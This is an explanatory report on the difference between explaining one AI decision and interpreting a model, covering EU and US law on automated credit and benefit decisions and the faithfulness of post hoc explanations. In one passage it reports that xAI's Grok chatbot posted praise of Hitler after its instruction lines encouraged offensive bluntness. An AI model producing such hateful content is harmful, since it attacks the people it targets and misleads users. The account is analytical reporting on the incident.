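# Explaining Individual AI Decisions, and How That Differs from Interpreting the Model

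## Explaining a model and explaining one of its decisions

Explaining an AI decision means showing how one particular result came about, such as why a bank turned down an applicant or why an agency stopped someone's payments. Interpreting an AI model means understanding how it turns inputs into outputs in general. Banks, employers and public agencies use AI to score, rank and recommend, and the people they score and rank mostly want to know about their own case.

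The distinction drew attention around 2017, in a dispute over the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect the following year. Researchers, government bodies and journalists had claimed that the regulation would create a "right to explanation" of automated decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, replied that people were using "explanation" to mean both how a system works in general and why it made a specific decision. This distinction does not depend on what the law requires. In their example of credit scoring, a lender can describe the kinds of data it uses, the general logic of the scoring and the score's purpose before anyone applies. But it can tell an applicant which of her own data counted, and how heavily, only after scoring her.

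### Two invented cases

An applicant asks a lender for a loan. The lender's software feeds data about the applicant into a scoring model, which returns a score of 530. The lender's cut-off is 600, so it refuses the loan.

In the other case, someone claims a benefit from a public agency. The agency's software retrieves documents that seem relevant to the claim. It passes them to a language model, a model that takes in text and writes text, along with a prompt containing the agency's instructions. The model returns a recommendation to reject the claim, and an official rejects it.

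A model is a trained mathematical function that turns an input into an output. During training, a computer adjusts the function's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. The system is the model together with its prompts, data sources, rules, cut-offs and human steps. The output is what the model returns for one input. The decision is what a person or organisation does to someone based on that output.

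| | The loan | The benefit claim |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The scoring function | The language model |
| Rest of the system | The source of the applicant's data, the cut-off of 600 | The prompt, the document search, the official |
| Output | A score of 530 | A recommendation to reject |
| Decision | The lender's refusal | The official's rejection |

The refusal depended on the lender's cut-off as well as the applicant's score of 530. If the cut-off had been 500, the applicant would have got the loan, and the people who built the model need not have known where the lender set it. Even a good account of how the model arrived at 530 therefore leaves out part of the reason for the refusal. In the benefit case, a person reviews the language model's output before the decision is made. That person may have studied the file for an hour or clicked "accept" within seconds, and studying the model won't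 reveal which.

### Four questions

Someone who asks why the lender refused the loan, or why the official rejected the claim, may be asking any of these:

1. How does the model compute its outputs?
2. What went into this case?
3. Which inputs made the difference?
4. Was the decision right under the rules?

The way the model computes its results is the same for every applicant and is fixed before any of them applies. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand that computation. It is high for a short points table, where a person can add up the score by hand. A model whose calculation is simple enough for a person to follow is called an interpretable model. Interpretability is low for a large language model, although researchers have tools for examining its internals.

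The decision record stores what went into each case. For the loan, this means the figures the software fed in and the version of the model that scored them. For the benefit claim, it means the exact prompt, the documents the search returned and what the official did with the recommendation. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, treats this as "traceability", separate from interpretability, and notes that without the right data, nobody can compute an explanation after the event.

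A record alone seldom shows which inputs made the difference, because that is a causal question. For example, would the score have reached 600 if the applicant's income had been higher and everything else the same? The direct way to find out is a rerun test, which involves running the system again with one thing changed and seeing whether the output changes. A language model can also write out reasons for its own recommendation, but these are more output, and they may or may not match what produced the recommendation.

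Judging whether the decision was right means comparing the facts with the rules, and a decision can be right even when it was reached for a bad reason. Suppose the benefit claim arrived after a deadline that bars late claims, but the language model recommended rejection because of a payslip belonging to someone else. The rejection is still correct. A letter that cites the deadline justifies the rejection, because it shows that the decision is right however anyone reached it, but it doesn't explain how the decision was actually reached.

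### Knowing the weights without knowing the case

An engineer with every weight of the language model in the benefit case, and unlimited time to study them, could not learn from them which documents the search returned on the day of the claim. The weights are the same whether the search fetched the right bank statement or another person's.

Companies that run language models have met this problem in practice. In March and April 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the models:

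- On March 4 the company lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had sat idle for over an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning on every later turn as well, until a fix on April 10.
- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that go with each request, limiting the length of replies. Engineers later removed prompt lines to measure the effect of each, found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and reverted the line on April 20.

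Anyone trying to explain one poor answer from April 5 would have had two possible causes to consider, the lower setting and the bug. To choose between them, they would have needed to know whether the user had changed the default and whether the session had sat idle, and neither fact is in the models' weights. Anthropic also reported that the API programmers use to reach the models directly was unaffected. This is good evidence that the problem was in the surrounding product. The company still took more than a week to find and confirm the bug, partly because two unrelated experiments masked it when people tried to reproduce it.

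On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public posts on X. In an apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company blamed "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", which it said was "independent of the underlying language model". According to another statement from the Grok account, reproduced by Willison (2025), the company looked for the cause by running ablations, which are tests that remove one piece at a time, and identified particular lines in the bot's instructions. One line encouraged bluntness that might offend the "politically correct", and another told the bot to match the tone and context of the post it was answering.

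Those tests are decent evidence that the lines made the difference. The description "independent of the underlying language model" is harder to accept, except in the narrow sense that nobody had altered the model. A model with different training might have responded to the same instructions with mild sarcasm. Removing lines from a prompt shows how they affected this model, but not how much of the behavior came from the lines and how much from the model.

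### Having the record without knowing why

In the reverse case, the lender has kept a complete record of the decision, including every figure about the applicant, the version of the model, the score, the cut-off and the time of the refusal. The investigator can enter the same figures and get 530 again, but still may not know why this applicant scored 530 when a neighbour with rather similar figures scored 610.

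With a points table, the record would be enough, because the table shows how many points each figure earns. Wachter and colleagues accept that when a lender uses a simple model and discloses it in full, people can work out the reasons for a specific decision even before the lender makes it. Most of the difficulty comes from more complex models. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* says that even the designers of systems that in effect train themselves typically cannot understand them. Disclosing the weights does not solve this problem. The abstract of *Seeing without knowing* warns against equating the ability to see a system with the ability to know how it works.

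The benefit case has the same gap. The agency can print the prompt, every retrieved document and the recommendation, but the printout does not show whether the model would have recommended rejection without the third document. To find out, somebody has to remove that document and run the system again.

Creel, a philosopher of science, makes the point more generally in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, using examples from climate models and particle physics. She distinguishes knowledge of the algorithm a program carries out, of how the code carries it out, and of the program as it ran on one occasion, with its actual hardware and input data. Improving one kind of knowledge sometimes improves another, she argues, but there is no necessary connection between them, and in many systems people can achieve only one. The third kind covers much of what a decision record holds, but not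 the lender's choice of 600 or the official's conduct, which are not part of the computation.

An explanation can be accurate even when the decision is wrong. For example, an applicant's file might contain a default that belongs to a stranger with the same name. If the record is complete and a rerun test shows that the default kept the score below 600, the lender can explain the decision accurately, and the applicant knows what to dispute.

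### The argument that internals are not needed

It may be possible to explain the decisions large models make about people even though the models' workings are hard to follow. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known argument for this. It came from a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists convened at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who began by surveying where American law requires people to explain their decisions. They found little consistency in when an explanation is required. A judge must give reasons for a criminal sentence, for example, but nobody can compel a jury to explain itself. What an explanation has to contain was much more consistent. People who demand one usually want to know whether and how certain factors affected the outcome.

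From this the group defined an explanation as a description, in terms a human can follow, of how a decision-maker took particular inputs and reached a particular conclusion. To be useful, an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases had different outcomes or two different cases had the same one. In the loan case, all three questions are about the inputs that made the difference.

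People who ask a loan officer for reasons do not expect a report on the signals passing through the officer's neurons, and could not use one. Similarly, the group argues, explaining an AI system's decision requires finding out how the inputs affected the result, not following the flow of bits through the system. Software is well suited to this because people can vary its inputs and run it again. To learn whether race played a part in a refusal, an investigator can submit the same application with only the race changed. If the outcome changes, race played a part. The lender does not have to reveal the inside of its model for this test.

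The group defined this in a way others can check. Let *x* be the inputs in one case and *ŷ* the model's prediction. An explanation is a simple rule, *eₓ*, that takes the same inputs and gives a prediction, *ỹ*. The rule is locally faithful if *ỹ* equals *ŷ* for this case and stays equal under small changes to *x*. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that income decided the outcome and that a slightly higher income would have been enough. The rule then predicts a loan at that higher income. An auditor can enter that income into the model, keep the other inputs the same and see whether the score reaches 600. By counting how often the rule and the model agree over many cases, the auditor can measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output.

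The comparison with people is fair, but it sets a low bar. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that humans are notoriously inaccurate when they give reasons after the fact. An AI system is easier to hold to account in one respect, because its decision can be rerun with the applicant's income changed, whereas a loan officer would remember the first interview. It is harder in another, because it does not automatically keep anything about its decisions, while a doctor who wrote nothing down can still answer questions later. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore want designers to store data from each decision so that others can reconstruct and probe it. Their argument relies heavily on knowing the model's inputs but does not require knowing how it computes.

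It also assumes that the inputs are things people care about, such as income, rather than pixels. To test whether a security camera's software treats women differently, one would need a second face that matched the first in everything except gender. Models can also infer characteristics that nobody gave them, such as age or gender from shopping data. So although a changed outcome in the paper's race example would show that race mattered, an unchanged outcome would not rule this out, because other inputs may be standing in for race. The paper proposes collecting protected characteristics and using them only for testing. It was also written with reproducible systems in mind, so it suits the scoring function better than the language model, which can return different text for the same prompt.

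Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR* argues that a right to explanation is feasible only when the model is interpretable. It criticizes post hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the model produces its output. The article argues that these explanations only approximate the model's reasoning, with no guarantee of accuracy, and that the approximation gets worse as models get more complex. A person who uses one to contest an unfair decision may be relying on a false account of how the model reached it.

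This is a serious objection to methods that build a simple stand-in for the model and describe that instead, but it has less force against the rerun test. When the auditor enters a higher income and gets a score of 605, that score is the real model's output for those inputs. Mittelstadt similarly holds that identifying a critically influential value can be enough to explain one output, without setting out every relationship inside the model. But a rerun shows only the effects of changes someone thought to try. It can show that a higher income would have secured the loan without explaining why the model puts so much weight on income, which is what an applicant who thinks the whole scheme is unfair wants to know. Much of the disagreement is about which of these people the explanation is for.

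### "Interpretability" and "explainability"

The literature uses the terms "interpretability" and "explainability" without agreeing on what they mean. In October 2026, Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, described the usage as inconsistent, with some authors distinguishing the terms and others using them interchangeably. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers who work on language-processing software. Seven regarded the terms as interchangeable. Ten said that interpretability concerns the model's inner workings, and ten that explainability concerns its output, regardless of what happens inside it. The sample is small, and the interviewers warn against generalising from it, but the same distinction appears in technical papers. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility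 prediction? (2026)*, for instance, defines interpretability by a model's internal mechanics and explainability by the ability to give an after-the-fact "reason or justification" for a specific output.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the two terms nearly the other way round. In NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, explainability concerns the mechanisms underlying a system's operation (the "how"), and interpretability concerns what the output means given the system's purpose (the "why"). An earlier report, NIST (2021), ties interpretation to the goals, values and preferences of the people who use the output. On this usage, a lender that told an applicant what a score of 530 means for the loan would be providing interpretability, and one that described the scoring function would be providing explainability. Most of the people Dhaini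 and colleagues interviewed would class describing the scoring function as interpretability. A contract that requires "an interpretable system" could therefore oblige a supplier to deliver quite different things, depending on whose definition the parties had in mind. NIST is revising the framework, so its wording may change.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC dropped the distinction. Their *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and uses "explainability" for everything, defining it as the property that lets a given audience comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. This is workable for a catalogue of methods but less helpful to someone who has to account for one refusal, because the same word covers both the workings of the model and the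 reasons for the refusal.

From here on, interpretability means the degree to which people can understand how a model computes its outputs, which is how most of those interviewees would define it. An explanation of a decision is an account of how that particular decision came about. The term "explainability" appears only where someone else's usage requires it.

The draft of the standard that ISO/IEC circulated in March 2025 uses "decision" for any content an AI system produces to fulfil its task, whether a category, a sentence or an image. By that definition, the score of 530 is the decision, and the cut-off of 600 has no part in explaining it. In this report, the 530 is an output, and the decision is the lender's refusal.

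## What the law requires an explanation to contain

The 2017 dispute over whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation largely ended in February 2025, when the EU's highest court held that it does. Other laws give similar rights but differ in who can claim an explanation, from whom, and what it must contain. A loan applicant refused in Vienna can seek an explanation under two EU laws. An applicant refused in Chicago is entitled to the lender's main reasons under a 1970s statute. If an official rejects a benefit claim on a language model's advice, the claimant may for now have no right to an explanation under any of these laws.

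### The refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the EU settled the point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An operator refused to give or extend the contract to a woman identified as CK because, according to an automated credit assessment, she could not afford it. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit scores, had made the assessment.

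Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to provide this information. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything beyond the two things it had already told her: a score, and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that this was not enough. The company still disclosed nothing more, and when CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city replied that the company had met its obligation.

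CK sued again, and a Vienna court now had to specify exactly what the company must hand over. It appointed an expert, who listed four things:

- the personal data about CK that went into the factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value CK received on each factor
- the intervals within which different data earn the same value.

So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted a list of the scores the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She had good reason to check, because the score the company had disclosed to her showed very good credit standing, yet the profile behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the company's account was untrue, and it asked the Court of Justice how much information CK could demand.

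### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

The Court first interpreted the word "meaningful". Some language versions of the GDPR use a word closer to "useful", while others use one closer to "relevant" or "important", and the Court decided that the information has to be all of these. It also read "logic involved" broadly, partly because the Czech and Polish versions use words for "procedure" and "principles".

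The Court then considered the purpose of the information. Article 22 of the GDPR lets people contest certain fully automated decisions and express their point of view, which they can hardly do without understanding the reasons. The Court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues had read the same article as covering only the general workings of a system. They pointed out that the GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision itself only in a recital, a part of the introductory text that is not binding. The Court used that recital to interpret the binding article.

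CK could therefore require the company to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement of faithfulness. If the operator had relied on a different calculation from the one the company described, the company's account of equal weighting explained the wrong result, however clear it was. The Court said the company would have to explain how it had reached the result the operator used, and why that result differed from the score it had given CK.

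The explanation also has to be concise and intelligible. The Court held that a company cannot meet this requirement by handing over a complex mathematical formula or by describing every step of the process in detail. This conflicts with the expert's list, whose second item was the formula. But the Court objected to complex formulas, so a lender with a short points table could probably still disclose the table and show the applicant how to add it up. However complicated the calculation is, the company still has to describe it so that the person can understand which of her data it used.

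The Court also said that in a case like CK's, the national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. For example, a lender could tell the applicant who scored 530 that she would have reached 600 if her income had been €400 a month higher.

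This was a suggestion to one national court about one kind of profiling, and the Court did not say which changes a company must report or how many. A lender could say that a different income would have got the applicant the loan, and leave out that a different postcode would have too. The lender's duty to make clear which data it used should stop it from hiding the postcode altogether, but the judgment does not expressly require the lender to say how much the postcode mattered.

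### Trade secrets, and who checks the explanation

Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, when it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see.

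This procedure also partly addresses the Vienna court's other worry, that a company could give a false explanation without anyone finding out. The Court did not give CK a right to the expert's list of other people's scores, but a judge who receives the formula and those scores can test whether the company's account is true. A company may therefore need two versions of its explanation, a short one in plain language for the applicant and a full one for a judge. A company that keeps only the short version will struggle to show that this version describes what "actually" happened, which is one reason for companies to log decisions as they make them.

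### Which decisions the GDPR covers

The right to an explanation applies only to decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way, which is narrower than the judgment's language might suggest. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the personal data, must provide the explanation. It normally has a month to answer a request.

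The invented loan refusal counts as an automated decision if the lender's software compares 530 with 600 and sends the refusal without human involvement. Often, however, a separate company produces the score and the lender makes the final decision. This used to leave a gap, because the scoring company could say it had made no decision, and the lender could say it didn't know how the score was calculated. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, for which it had put CK's case on hold, the Court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The Court's aim was to make the company able to explain the score responsible for doing so. The lender still sets the cut-off, so an applicant who wants a full explanation has to ask both companies.

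The benefit claim is a harder case because the claimant's right to an explanation depends on how the official used the recommendation. If the official read the file and gave the recommendation real thought, the decision was not solely automated. The claimant can still get a copy of her personal data under Article 15, but not an explanation of the language model's part in the rejection. If the official clicked "accept" within seconds, she can argue from *SCHUFA* that the recommendation was in effect the decision. She needs evidence of what the official did, which the agency holds.

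As of early December 2026, the EU has not amended Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The draft would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions. It would also let a company treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (Duball, 2026) reported on November 23 that talks between the Commission, the Council and the European Parliament had not yet begun. The responsible commissioner hoped to have the Parliament's position in the first quarter of 2027, and an adviser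 in the Parliament expected its negotiations to run past February.

Changes to the right of access could matter as much as changes to Article 22, because the Court found the right to an explanation in Article 15. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), which reports on a study from the European Trade Union Institute, notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work. The study argues that the package would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

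### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation. People request the explanation from the deployer, which uses the AI system, rather than from the provider, which develops it. A benefit claimant would therefore write to the agency, not to the company that built its software.

She can request an explanation if the agency made its decision "on the basis of" the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. That list includes systems for selecting job applicants, scoring creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, assessing students, and evaluating eligibility for public benefits. The decision must have legal effects or affect her in a similarly significant way, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 does not contain the word "solely", so the official's involvement does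 not defeat her claim, even if the official read the file carefully.

The agency must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of two things. The first is the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure. The agency would have to tell her that a language model read the retrieved documents and recommended rejection, and presumably what the official did next.

The explanation must also cover the "main elements of the decision taken", which is a vaguer requirement. These could be just the facts on which the official relied, such as a missed deadline, or they could also include whatever led the model to recommend rejection. If the official simply adopted the recommendation, it is hard to see how the agency could describe the main elements of the decision without explaining what led the model to make it. According to the recital reproduced by Springlex, a website that republishes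 EU legislation, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, which also favours the broader reading.

The European consumer organisation BEUC argues for fuller explanations in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), saying that the reasoning of the Dun & Bradstreet judgment carries over to Article 86. It says an explanation should cover the system's purpose, the specific data and other inputs used, how the system used them and how it reached the outcome. The explanation should also let people spot breaches of the AI Act, such as a lack of effective human oversight, so that they can complain to the authorities. The first part is persuasive, because both laws are meant to let people act on what they learn. The second part reads more into Article 86 than it says. An agency can describe the role of its software and the main elements of a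 rejection without reporting whether anybody validated the software properly. BEUC seems to recognise the uncertainty, since it asks the EU for guidelines and, if those fail, for new legislation.

Article 86 has several exclusions:

- It does not cover the critical infrastructure systems in point 2 of Annex III, such as those that manage road traffic or the water supply.
- EU law, or national law that complies with it, can create further exceptions.
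- It applies only as far as no other EU law already provides the same right. BEUC takes this to mean that where a person can get an explanation under the GDPR, Article 86 does not apply.

The last exclusion leaves Article 86 mainly for decisions in which a person took part. The definition of "high-risk" narrows it further. Annex III's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A provider may also conclude that a listed system is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task and does not materially influence decisions. Software that sorts incoming letters might qualify for this exemption, but a model that recommends rejecting claims should not. *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026) summarises draft Commission guidelines under which human involvement makes no difference to whether a system counts as high-risk, so an agency could not avoid Article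 86 just by showing that an official took part in the decision.

### When Article 86 takes effect

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, mainly to give companies more time. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the revised text. Under Article 113, the Act applies from August 2, 2026, with a list of exceptions. For systems in Annex III, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules on which systems are high-risk and most of the resulting duties, apply only from December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which is not among the exceptions. The European Commission's *Article 86* page, which marks amended passages, shows no change to the article's wording.

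On a literal reading, then, Article 86 has applied since August 2026, the date given on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page. In *Digital Omnibus AI*, the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte advises companies in general terms to check each provision's date and not to assume a blanket postponement.

The Commission reads the law differently. It addressed Article 86 in one of the slides it used to present its proposal to the member states in December 2025, which the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) reproduces. The Commission reasoned that no system counts as high-risk yet, because Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk and is in the postponed part of Chapter III. On this reading, even if Article 86 already applies, it has no practical effect because nobody has to comply with it yet.

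The Commission was describing a proposal, but the final law postpones the same section, so the argument still applies. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that the list exists today. This is a weaker argument, because the heading of Annex III describes its contents as the high-risk systems "referred to in Article 6(2)", and that article is postponed. The Commission is probably right, though its view does not bind the courts. Lawyers have given the question little attention. Kowalski, writing in August 2026, sets out what the EU postponed and what now applies but does not place Article 86 in either group. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* give the new dates but do not mention Article 86.

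The wait could be longer for systems already in use. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were in service before the new dates only if the design later changes significantly. A lender that installs its scoring software in 2027 and never redesigns it might therefore never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. The law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which Microsoft promoted, describes this exemption as relief from Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. On that reading, Article 86 could still apply to older systems. But Article 111(2) refers to "this Regulation" rather than to those sections, so the wider exemption fits the wording better.

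Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 at the latest, even if the design has not changed. If the agency's system is already running, the claimant in the benefit case could have to wait until then. In the meantime she depends mostly on national administrative law, which commonly requires agencies to give reasons for their decisions but was not written with language models in mind.

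### The Consumer Credit Directive

Loan applicants in the EU are better placed. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, covers creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing of personal data. The directive was due to apply from November 20, 2026, and covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. Because it is a directive, each member state has to write it into national law, and applicants rely on the national version.

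The applicant can ask the lender for human intervention whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing, even if a loan officer made the final decision. As part of that intervention, the lender has to give her a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. She may also give her own point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The lender has to tell her about these rights, since an applicant who does not know that software was involved would have no reason to use them.

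This gives the applicant with the score of 530 more than the GDPR alone does. The lender has to explain how the automated assessment affected its decision, which it can hardly do without mentioning the cut-off of 600. It cannot refer her to the scoring company for that explanation. The review also lets her ask whether the refusal was right. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide an equivalent right, so it will probably add little for consumer loans even after 2027.

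### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since long before machine learning was common. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending, requires a lender to give specific reasons when it takes "adverse action", such as turning down an application. Regulation B, issued by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), sets out the detailed rules. A lender generally has to notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either include the reasons or tell her that she can request them. These requirements apply whether a person, a points table or a neural network made the decision.

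Regulation B requires a lender to give the principal reasons for its decision. It expressly bars the lender from simply saying that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or that her score was too low. "Your score was 530 and we require 600" is therefore not a lawful statement of reasons, even if it is true. The lender must name the factors that produced the low score, such as income or length of employment.

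The official commentary on the regulation adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. This is close to the Court of Justice's "actually applied" and has a similar consequence. A lender that asked a language model to write plausible reasons for a refusal would break the rule if the scoring model had not used the factors they cite. The lender also may not leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason for her low score, the lender must include it in the notice, even though she may not see how it relates to repaying a loan.

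In other respects the American rule requires less. The commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and it does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice can list "length of residence" without stating that the residence was too short or how much longer it needed to be.

The commentary also describes ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose those people average about 600 and an applicant scores 530, falling 40 points short of them on income, 20 on length of employment and 10 on recent loan applications. The lender would list income first. Another accepted method compares her with all applicants, which can put the factors in a different order.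 So two lenders with identical models could lawfully give the same person different main reasons. She couldn't learn from either list what would have got her the loan, because matching the average on income alone would still have left her at only 570. Comparing points in this way also requires each factor to have its own points, which is true of a points table but not of many newer models.

Under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that relied on a credit score from a reporting agency must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. According to the Regulation B commentary, the lender must still give its own reasons for the decision, which may differ from the factors behind the score.

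In a 2022 circular, the CFPB said that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders against choosing the closest reason on the regulation's sample form when the real reason was something else, such as details of the applicant's spending. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone citing either circular should first check its current status. The duty to give specific reasons does not depend on the circulars, because it comes from the statute and Regulation B, neither of which has an exception for models that are hard to understand.

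### The four laws compared

None of these laws requires the explanation itself to show that the decision was right, although some scholars think they should. The last column of the table refers to the four questions set out earlier: how the model computes its outputs (1), what went into the case (2), which inputs made the difference (3) and whether the decision was right under the rules (4).

| Law | Trigger | Who must explain | Required content | Questions |
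|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | A request about a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The controller, including a scoring company if the lender draws strongly on its score | The procedure and principles actually applied, including which personal data the controller used | 2 and 3, and 1 in outline |
| AI Act, Article 86 (no practical effect before December 2027, on the Commission's reading) | A request about a decision based on a high-risk system in Annex III, except critical infrastructure | The deployer | The AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | 2, and 3 at least in part |
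| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A request about a creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | The lender | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, and its effects on the decision | 3, and 1 in outline; the applicant can raise 4 by asking for a review |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Adverse action on credit, with or without AI | The lender | The specific principal reasons, taken from factors the lender actually considered or scored | 3 |

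## Does being able to explain decisions cost accuracy?

Before anyone applies for a loan, the lender chooses a scoring model, which could be a points table or a neural network that nobody can follow. People often worry that the points table will predict repayment less accurately, so that applicants get explanations but the lender makes more bad loans and mistakenly refuses more people.

That worry combines three claims:

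- Interpretable models predict less well than complex ones.
- Explaining a complex model after it has produced its output makes it less accurate.
- A duty to explain decisions rules out the most accurate model.

Explaining a model afterwards cannot make it less accurate. Interpretable models sometimes predict less well, but the difference is often small on the kind of data lenders use. How much accuracy a lender loses under a duty to explain depends on that difference and on how faithfully the lender can explain a complex model.

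### Explaining a complex model leaves it unchanged

A post hoc explanation comes after the output, so it can't change it. If the lender's network returns a score of 530 and other software then calculates how much income contributed, the score is still 530. The network makes the same mistakes even if the lender does this for every applicant.

Explaining decisions does take computing time. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) timed several explanation methods on the same predictor in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*. One widely used method, KernelSHAP, needed about 54 seconds to predict and explain a single case, and another, LIME, needed about 15 seconds. Methods that did most of their computation in advance needed about 27 milliseconds.

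The main danger is that the explanation misdescribes the model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a simplified stand-in for a model must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the model could replace it. A stand-in that matches the model in 90% of cases misdescribes the other 10%. Even one that matches almost perfectly can give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in her data, so a stand-in could predict the model's outputs fairly well from race. An explanation based on that stand-in would attribute a black defendant's high-risk rating to his race, although the model never used race.

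Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured how much an explanation conveys about a model. They reasoned that if an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, it should let someone predict the model's outputs. They turned each explanation into one curve per input, added up the curves' values for each new case and compared the totals with the model's actual outputs. Across 13 datasets, SHAP's curves reproduced about 80% of the variation in the outputs and LIME's about 54%. LIME's figure rose to 76% once they rescaled its curves, so part of its shortfall came from the curves' scale.

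SHAP's shares for one case always add up to that case's output, so these percentages are not error rates for individual explanations. The missing 20% is the loss from treating the shares as a general rule, for example when an applicant uses them to guess how a higher income would change her score.

### How the idea of a trade-off took hold

The statistician Leo Breiman made the classic case for a trade-off in his 2001 essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) summarises his view that machine learning has two objectives, predicting outcomes for new cases and learning how the inputs relate to the outcome. Breiman thought the simple models that statisticians liked for learning these relationships often predicted poorly. He gave a single decision tree an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. He gave random forests, his own method of combining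 the votes of many trees, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

In the same essay, Breiman noted that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Others later used this observation to argue against him.

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network predicted best, but the researchers chose a simpler model because they worried about what the network might have learned. A rule-learning method trained on the same data had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care, where they got better treatment. Sending them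 home could have killed some of them. The network had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else it had learned.

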